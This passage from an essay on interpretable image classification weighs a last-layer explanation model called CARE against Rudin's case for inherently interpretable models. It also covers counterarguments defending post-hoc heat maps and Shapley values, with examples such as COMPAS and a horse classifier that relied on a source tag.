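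Showing the contributions and comparing them between the two leading classes would fix this in the simplified layer, with almost no extra computation. In the real layer, the nonlinear network prevents an exact split into contributions.

The backbone leaves a larger gap. CARE's maps show how the last layer combines patch vectors that eleven earlier layers have already mixed, so a map can highlight a patch that shows branches but whose vector carries information about the bird's breast. CARE's backbone also belongs to the same DINOv2 family as the larger model with the rogue background patches, so it may have them too.

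### Rudin's argument and the accuracy cost

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building the explanation into the decision. Rudin argues that an explanation produced by a second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

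Rudin also objects that agreement between two models doesn't show that they use the same features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model based on race can approximate one that uses only the other two. This is the same problem as in the two-patch example, and it applies directly to FLINT and IA-ViT.

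CARE avoids this objection because no second model explains the first. It also partly addresses Rudin's complaint that heat maps show only which parts of an image a network attends to, and can be almost identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". CARE has a separate map for each class, and the classes compete through those maps. However, the maps still don't show what the network does with the patches it attends to.

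Accuracy is the harder issue. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability *necessarily* reduces accuracy. The strongest evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. For images, Rudin cites a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples, such as a typical blue jay's head, and is about as accurate as the network it was built from.

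CARE's 11-point loss on birds doesn't refute this, since a different interpretable design might do better. *Keeping Parts Honest* reported 90.7% on bird species with a transformer that processes each part separately, but its training differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. CARE's loss does show that a particular design can lose a lot of accuracy. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. CARE wouldn't trigger that ban on CUB, because it is less accurate than the linear classifier. It also doesn't clearly count as interpretable, because it shares the linear classifier's opaque backbone and explains only the last layer.

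One reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. In the earlier example of a classifier that uses only the tag, the Shapley values of 0.8 for the tag and 0 for the horse's head are correct, but they could not replace the classifier. Rudin's argument applies to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, not to correct measurements of its behaviour. Rudin would call such measurements "summaries of predictions", but a summary may be all a user needs to discover a shortcut.

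Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that approximations can help people use the model. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also displayed heat maps, partly because they were better at overruling its mistakes. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adds that science routinely relies on deliberate simplifications that are not strictly true, so the task is to separate these from deceptive explanations. These are good arguments for using imperfect maps, but not for calling them faithful. The benefit isn't reliable either, since Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people defer to the system more or perform worse.

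In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reject post-hoc explanations as rationalisations but doubt that interpretable models can replace large image and text models. They would base trust on evidence that a system is reliable and its use ethically justified, much as doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. On that view, the more accurate linear classifier could be the better choice. But a system also has to be reliable outside the test collection. The horse classifier did very well on its own collection, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag through post-hoc heat maps.
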